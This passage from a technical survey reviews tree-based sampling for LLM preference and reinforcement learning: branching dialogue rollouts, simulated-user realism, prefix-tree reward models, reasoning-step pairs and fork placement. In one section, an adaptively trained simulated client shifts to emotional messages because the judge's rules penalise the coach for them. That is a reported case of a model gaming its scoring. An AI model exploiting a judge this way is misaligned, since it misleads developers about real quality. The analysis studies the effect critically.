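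In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) limit how far each branch extends. They look far ahead from early replies, which set the direction of the conversation, and little or not at all from late ones. The model then continues from one randomly chosen reply. With this method, the computation required grows as a power of the conversation's length instead of exponentially.

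They tested the method on casual chat with video-game characters. A simulated user, fine-tuned on real players' conversations, could end the chat at any point, and the reward was the estimated chance that the chat would continue. The last column shows how many exchanges chats with a 14-billion-parameter model lasted. The average before reinforcement learning was 3.91.

| Method | Maximum turns in training | Messages per tree | Seconds per training step | Average exchanges |
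|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no look-ahead | 10 | 80 | 24.2 | 4.11 |
| Full tree | 4 | about 4,096 | 144.6 | 4.20 |
| Limited look-ahead | 10 | about 946 | 39.4 | 5.23 |

The full tree took six times as long per step as GRPO for almost no gain. When Peng and colleagues limited their own method to four turns, it averaged 4.11 exchanges, the same as GRPO. The benefit seems to require longer simulated conversations, which are impractical with a full tree. In a separate test that added the parts of the method one at a time, averaging rewards back through the tree raised the length from 4.53 to 5.23 exchanges.

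Five people also held 20 conversations with each model. Their conversations averaged 4.95 exchanges with limited look-ahead and 4.60 with GRPO. But they rated the two models almost equally engaging, at 2.77 and 2.72 out of 4, and rated the model without reinforcement learning 2.79. Keeping people talking is also a questionable goal. Baruch and colleagues' best-rated therapist had shorter sessions than the untrained one, at 34 turns compared with 44.

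Pruning reduces computation by abandoning some branches early. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) scores unfinished attempts at regular intervals on tasks where a model takes many actions, and uses the scores to expand, keep or drop each attempt. The scores affect only how computation is divided among the attempts, and the final reward still comes from the task.

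In dialogue, pruning could bring back the problem the tree was meant to solve, because a scorer that undervalues clarifying questions will cut those branches before the questions can lead to better answers. Pruning can also distort the averages. In the opening example, the direct answer's endings score 0, 0.5 and 0. If the software prunes the two failures and averages only the remaining branch, the score rises from 0.17 to 0.5. To prevent this, pruned branches need to count as failures, or sibling replies need equal budgets.

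Comparing trees with separate conversations on an equal budget also requires some care. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a branch that starts at a random point takes about half as much generation as a full run, so $M$ full runs with $N$ branches each take about as much as $M(1 + N/2)$ full runs. Four runs with six branches each therefore take about as much generation as 16 separate runs, but they have 28 endings to grade instead of 16. If grading is expensive, as it would be with human judges, the trees need a larger budget. Savage's comparison has the same imbalance.

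### How far to trust a simulated user

More branches reduce the noise in a reply's score, but they do not correct for a simulated user who behaves unlike a real one. The resulting error is harmless if it raises the scores of all siblings equally, but harmful if it favours one kind of reply. For example, a simulated user who patiently answers every question makes asking questions look too good, while one who volunteers all the details at the start makes it look pointless.

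*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that in customer-service tasks, simulated users are more polite than people, give relevant information upfront and put up with mistakes. An AI agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

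The clearest evidence about training comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else fixed. One simulated user was a model told to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Model judges scored the assistants' conversations out of 100, and 283 people compared assistants during writing tasks.

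| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Wins against untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the score by 20 points in tests with the same simulated user, but brought no improvement with people. Savage and Baruch and colleagues both tested their models with the kind of simulated user and judge they had trained with, so some of their gains may disappear with real patients. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, a larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned one did.

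An adaptive user can also become less realistic. In Long and colleagues' study, the judge classed 13.5% of the client's turns as mainly emotional before co-training and 82.5% after eight rounds. Under the judge's rules, a coach gets low marks for trying to draw out reasons to change while a client is upset, so emotional messages were an easy way to lower the coach's score. Against this client, the trained coach beat GPT-5.5, which had the full scoring rules in its prompt, by 0.92 points. With three other simulated clients, the trained coach led by less than 0.1 points with two of them and trailed with the third.

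A trained practitioner agreed with that study's judge on 62 of 80 pairs. Agreement was 90% in round 3, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. Long and colleagues think the later pairs were harder to judge because both replies had become competent. For this check, they chose the pairs with the widest score gaps, so agreement on typical training pairs is probably lower.

Suh and colleagues suggest simulating short continuations of real conversations, which gives the simulated user less time to drift. Human-written conversation trees such as OpenAssistant's could supply the starting points, including some where the assistant has just given a poor reply.

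## Trees inside a single reply

A simulated conversation branches between messages, but a tree can also branch partway through one message. Suppose a model answers the basil question four times, and some of the answers begin the same way:

| Opening | Ending |
|---|---|
| Feel the soil first. | If it is wet, stop watering. |
| Feel the soil first. | If it is dry, water it now. |
| Basil needs plenty of light. | Move the pot to a sunny window. |
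| Basil needs plenty of light. | Turn the pot once a week. |

These four replies form a *prefix tree*. Each path from the prompt to the end of a branch is one complete reply, written entirely by the model. Unlike the conversation tree, where the user's "Soaking wet" came between one fork and the next, this tree has no user messages between forks, so it has no information about how a user might react or what the model should do next.

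Comparisons are simpler, though, because all four replies answer the same message in the same context. This makes them siblings with K = 4, whichever branch they are on. A judge can compare any two of them, and the unknown term in DPO cancels for every pair. Messages 6 and 9 of the conversation tree could not form such a pair.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a tree against independent samples. It compares reward models trained on pairs from prefix trees with those trained on pairs of independently sampled replies.

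### Growing a tree of replies

Their software builds each tree as follows:

1. The model answers the prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token. The software counts the clauses in this answer and divides by the tree's maximum depth, which is 3. The result is the minimum number of clauses in a segment.
2. The model begins two different replies.
3. When a segment is long enough and the model reaches a punctuation mark such as a full stop, the branch splits in two.
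4. At depth 3 the splitting stops, and the model finishes each reply. The software abandons any branch that exceeds the length limit.

This gives at most 2³ = 8 replies per prompt, and the software draws pairs of finished replies at random. In a full tree, four of the seven possible partners for any reply start with the other opening, so 57% of pairs share no text beyond the prompt, much like ordinary flat pairs.

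The sampling temperature starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.2 at each level, so the openings are varied and the endings more stable. A small bonus raises the temperature when a branch overlaps with its sibling, but never above that of the previous segment. The team sampled the independent replies at a constant temperature of 1.2.

### Uncertainty as distance

Qiu and colleagues also have a theory of why trees might help. It treats every possible reply to a prompt as a point on a map. A line joins two points if a judge has compared the replies, or if the pretrained model already represents them as similar, so that one reply's score helps predict the other's. Each line carries some uncertainty about the difference between the two scores.

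Most pairs of replies are never compared directly, so a reward model must estimate the difference between them from a chain of comparisons with other replies. If a person scores praise of Python about 10 points above praise of Java, and praise of Java about 5 above praise of C, then praise of Python should score about 15 above praise of C. The variances of these differences add up along the chain. The distance between two replies is the total variance along the least uncertain chain, and a good dataset makes the average distance small.

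Replies in a tree that share an opening are similar, so a comparison involving one can be linked to a comparison involving another with little added uncertainty. But the tree also covers less of the range of possible replies, so an arbitrary reply may be very different from the most similar one that a judge has seen.

Which effect is larger depends on the task and the amount of data. To describe the task, Qiu and colleagues divide all possible replies into $M$ groups of similar size and ask how much uncertainty remains within a group. This uncertainty falls as $M$ grows, and in the tasks they regard as most diverse, it is proportional to $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The table shows which method has the smaller bound on uncertainty after $n$ comparisons, and by what factor.

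| Uncertainty within groups falls with | Scarce preference data | Plentiful preference data |
|---|---|---|
| a power of $M$ | Tree, by $(\log n)^{1-\alpha} / \log\log n$ | Independent replies, by $(\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$ |
| a power of $\log M$ | Tie | Tie |
| something slower still | Tie | Tie |

("Scarce" here stands for a technical condition, that similarity alone leaves a lot of uncertainty between replies.)

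The paper's main theoretical result, that trees reduce uncertainty by a factor of up to $\log n / \log\log n$, comes from the top left cell. With 20,000 comparisons, that limit is about 4.3, but it applies only as $\alpha$ approaches 0. At $\alpha$ = 0.5 the factor is 1.4, and above about 0.64 it is less than 1, so the tree would need more data to do better than independent replies. If data is plentiful and $\alpha$ is 0.5, independent replies give lower uncertainty by a factor of 2.5. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formulas omit constants.

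The theory also compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on the tree's uncertainty does not prove that the uncertainty itself is lower. The theorem describes what happens as the number of comparisons between replies to one prompt grows, but the trees in the experiments have at most eight replies per prompt, or 28 possible pairs. The theorem is a reason to try trees, but it can't predict how well they will work at that scale.

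### Tree pairs against independent pairs

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks: conversation with prompts from HH-RLHF, school math from GSM-8K, and summaries of dialogues from DialogueSum. All the starting models had 7 billion parameters. For each task, the team collected about 20,000 pairs per method and had GPT-4 label them. They trained a reward model on each set of pairs and used it to tune the starting model with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' answers to new prompts. The table shows how often the first model won.

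| Task | Independent pairs against starting model | Tree pairs against starting model | Tree pairs against independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| GSM-8K | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| DialogueSum | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

The tree performed best on all three tasks. Its lead was largest in open conversation, which is probably the most diverse of them. The order of the leads therefore fits the theory, but three tasks are too few to test it.

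The 74% on HH-RLHF is surprisingly high. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two columns imply that the tree version would beat the independent version about 58% of the time on each task. The DialogueSum result matches that figure, and the GSM-8K result is fairly close. On HH-RLHF, the two trained models may have differed in some trait that GPT-4 consistently favoured, such as brevity. GPT-4 was instructed to watch for verbose replies.

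Accuracy on GSM-8K is better evidence because it does not depend on GPT-4's judgments. The starting model answered 36% of test problems correctly, the model trained with independent pairs 43%, and the one trained with tree pairs 51%. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a gap of 8 points is about four standard errors, although that doesn't account for variation between training runs. The independent replies used to train the reward model were correct slightly more often than the tree replies, so the tree version's higher accuracy did not come from having more correct answers in its training data.

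In another test, the starting conversation model wrote between 4 and 512 replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the conversation model was trained on those picks. Results kept improving as the number of replies grew when the tree reward model made the picks, but changed little with the other reward model. This suggests that training on tree pairs made the reward model better at telling good replies apart.

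The same test showed that tree pairs work best when both replies are complete. Reward models did worse when the team mixed in replies that stopped at an internal fork, so the benefit does not seem to come from judging incomplete replies.

The tree also reduced the text to judge on two of the three tasks. The table gives the average reply length, with and without the opening that two replies share.

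| Task | Independent replies | Tree, shared opening counted | Tree, shared opening left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 427 | 364 | 316 |
| GSM-8K | 325 | 282 | 245 |
| DialogueSum | 152 | 177 | 151 |
| Average | 301 | 274 | 237 |

The average length falls by 9% with the opening counted and by 21% without it. A judge who reads the opening once and then both endings would read about 15% less. On DialogueSum, the tree's replies were 16% longer with the opening counted, and leaving it out only removed that difference. On the other two tasks, the tree's replies were shorter even with the opening counted, so part of the reduction does not come from shared openings.

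### What else differed between the two methods

The experiment changed how replies were sampled as well as how the data was structured. Before the bonus, the temperatures at the tree's three levels average 1.2, the same as for the independent replies, but the tree has more randomness at the start and less at the end. The bonus also makes siblings differ more. Varied replies helped in Meta's tests for Community Alignment, so some of the tree's advantage may come from variety. Comparing a tree without the bonus to independent replies sampled at a temperature that falls from 1.4 to 1.0 would show how much the tree itself contributes.

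The judge's task differed too. When two replies shared an opening, GPT-4 received it as part of the context and compared only what followed. This may have made its labels more consistent by limiting the comparison to the text that differed.

No person labelled any of the pairs. GPT-4's biases affected both methods, so they don't automatically favour the tree. The team calculated the saving in reading but did not measure anyone's time. People might also find it harder to compare two replies that differ only in their last few sentences.

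The prediction that independent replies work better than trees when data is plentiful remains untested. Qiu and colleagues increased the tree data from 21,000 to 42,000 and 85,000 comparisons, which improved the results, but did not do the same for independent replies.

The team leaves multi-turn dialogue to future work. Many chat products let a user edit an earlier message and start a new branch, and the team hopes to apply its method to comparisons between any two points in such a tree. Comparing replies across branches would be a problem because they answer different contexts. The 65% average win rate is therefore evidence for branching within a reply, but it provides little evidence about conversation trees like OpenAssistant's.

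### Continuing from the wrong answer

Researchers also use the term "preference tree" for data on reasoning problems. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced UltraInteract, a dataset of about 86,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic and 220,000 pairs of solutions. The researchers used it to train the Eurus family of models.

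For each problem, the team collects one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solution ends its branch. After the incorrect one, a Python interpreter returns the result of running the code, GPT-4 points out the error, and the model tries again. This produces another pair of correct and incorrect solutions, and the process can run for up to five turns.

UltraInteract's trees are closer to conversation trees than to prefix trees, because other messages come between the forks. They have K = 2 and continue from only one reply, as in HH-RLHF. That reply is always the wrong one, so every later pair is about recovering from a mistake, like row E in the basil example. However, about 83% of the dataset's recorded solution attempts last only one turn.

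For imitation training, Yuan and colleagues got better results when they discarded the earlier turns and kept only the correct solutions. They used the multi-turn pairs in the preference stage, where they compared DPO with KTO and NCA. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first column averages 12 tests, and the last two show success within five turns.

| Training | Average | Multi-turn programming | Multi-turn mathematics |
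|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.5 | 15.4% | 28.4% |
| Then DPO | 44.5 | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| Then KTO | 48.8 | 19.1% | 43.6% |
| Then NCA | 48.1 | 21.3% | 38.7% |

All three methods improved multi-turn performance, even DPO, which lowered the overall average. Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to UltraInteract, since the imitation stage had used only its single-turn solutions. But the preference stage also included 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Training a model on the same pairs without their earlier turns would show how much those turns contributed.

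"Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees" suggests that DPO did badly because it only widens the gap in probability between a correct and an incorrect solution. During training, the correct solutions became less probable than in the starting model, while the incorrect ones fell even further. KTO and NCA made the correct solutions more probable. Raising their probability matters more in mathematics than in chat, because a problem has far fewer correct solutions than incorrect ones.

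The team applied the same idea to its reward model by adding two terms to the pairwise loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

These terms push the score of a correct solution above zero and the score of an incorrect one below it. The pairwise loss alone can't do this, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The extra terms raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 77.5% to 87.0%, and on its hard chat questions from 59.9% to 65.3%. A developer could add the same terms when training on flat pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

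### Pairs of reasoning steps

Some methods branch at each step of a single solution. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes its pairs from a *tree-of-thought* search, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning before answering. At each step, the model proposes ten next steps, rates them itself, and keeps the best five. When the search ends, each step on the chosen path becomes a preferred reply and its alternatives become rejected replies, with the question and earlier steps as context.

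DPO on these pairs trains the model to find good steps without searching. The table shows average accuracy across seven question-answering, fact-checking and arithmetic datasets.

| Model | Imitating the chosen path | DPO on sibling steps | Searching for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.3% | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 43.1% | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 49.1% | 47.8% |

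Training on sibling steps scored 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than imitation and roughly matched the full search, which takes about 57 times as long per answer. The rejected steps therefore provided useful information beyond what was in the chosen path.

Zhang and colleagues also tried pairing whole solutions from the same tree, and found a weakness in how DPO handles shared text. Suppose two solutions have the same opening $p$ but different endings $a$ and $b$. In the earlier notation, where $g$ is the rise in log-probability during training,

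$$g(pa) - g(pb) = \big[g(p) + g(a \mid p)\big] - \big[g(p) + g(b \mid p)\big] = g(a \mid p) - g(b \mid p).$$

The opening shared by two replies cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss is the same whether a developer stores the opening in both replies or in the context. The pair trains the model only on the text after the fork. In this dataset, the shared opening made up 28% of the text. With step-level pairs, the model also learns from the opening, because each step in it has its own comparison.

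On Bamboogle, a dataset of 125 questions, training on step-level pairs scored 32.0%, and training on whole-solution pairs did 4.6% worse in relative terms. That difference is only about two questions, so it is weak evidence for the explanation. Step-level training can also produce more pairs from each search, which might account for some of the gain.

In other ablations on Bamboogle, using the lowest-rated alternative as the rejected step worked about as well as using any step off the chosen path. The number of questions mattered more. Training on pairs from fewer than 80 questions made the model worse than no training, and the gains levelled off after about 120 questions.

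The labels are limited because no one checks the steps against a correct answer, so a rejected step might have led to a good solution. The search also drops half of the proposed steps each time. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, if a search drops every path to a correct answer, later computation cannot recover that answer.

### Learning from all the branches

Training on pairs also uses only part of the tree. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) instead trains on ten ranked solutions to each problem. Two come from an existing dataset, and a model wrote the other eight by continuing from intermediate steps of the correct dataset solution. ChatGPT scores the solutions, and the training loss weights pairs by rank, as LiPO-λ does. A second component gives different weights to different steps.

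On four mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model averaged 54.4% with this method and 50.9% with DPO. Removing the list ranking lowered the average by 2.4 points, while removing the step weights lowered it by only 0.4. For a second model, the drops were 1.2 and 0.25 points. Most of the gain therefore came from ranking more solutions, which a flat list of independent solutions also allows. The method lowered Qwen2's score on the programming test HumanEval from 75.0% to 65.9%, while DPO lowered it to 68.3%.

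If the problems have known answers, a tree's endings can also be used to label its steps. *MedCoast* (2026), a method for biomedical questions, scores each partial solution by the share of correct endings below it and its distance from the nearest correct ending. It then trains a reward model on pairs of siblings, with a loss that accounts for the difference in their scores. Other researchers apply the same averaging to simulated conversations, but *MedCoast* doesn't need a simulated user and uses an answer key instead of a judge.

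### Where the branches should go

Recent work on trees within replies has focused on reinforcement learning, where the aim is to identify which part of a solution deserves credit, but the underlying comparison is the same. *BranPO* (2026) describes a good and a bad continuation of the same text as an implicit preference pair and links its training method to DPO.

Where the tree forks can matter a great deal. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) points out that when a solution is almost certain to succeed or fail, nearly all its continuations will have the same outcome, so forking there teaches the model very little. Its method interrupts a solution at line breaks, asks the model for its current answer, and forks just before the step that changes that answer most.

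In one example, the team compared ten forks chosen this way with ten placed where the model was least sure of its next words. The first set captured 3.6 times as much of the change in the chance of success. Six forks in the second set fell in a stretch where the answer was already settled but the model was still unsure of its wording.

The team then trained models with several fork rules, keeping the number of solutions the same. On OLMo-3-7B, its method beat the best alternative by 2.6 points on mathematics overall and by 6.5 points on medium-difficulty programming problems. Every version used a tree, so the experiment shows that better forks help but doesn't compare trees with independent samples. Qiu and colleagues space their forks by counting clauses, regardless of the reply's content, so their trees may have room for improvement.

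The best unit can also depend on the task. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) samples several ideas for an algorithm and several programs for each idea. It gives the idea and the program separate training signals, so that one badly written program does not count against a good idea.

*Z-1* (2026) compares three ways of training a simulated robot to turn on a tap: independent attempts, attempts that branch once from a shared opening, and a full prefix tree. The tree reached the highest success rate, but its training was less stable, and branching once gave a better balance of success and stability. These results come from one task, and controlling a robot is very different from writing replies.

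A developer can sometimes build a tree from replies that were sampled independently. *LEAF* (2026), a method for models that process speech, groups complete replies that happen to start with the same tokens. It uses the groups to estimate which openings lead to better results, and generates no extra text. This works only if independent replies often begin alike, which is more likely for short factual answers than for open conversation.

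Storing or processing replies as a tree can also save computation, even if the model learns nothing new from it. Suppose eight replies each have three segments of equal length and form a full tree. Written separately, they contain 24 segments, but the tree has only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, which is 42% less text to generate. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) describes how ordinary training software loses this saving by processing every reply as a separate sequence, and how to process the shared text once instead. The same approach works for earlier turns of a conversation, so a developer with many flat pairs could save computation by matching their shared openings, without changing the data.
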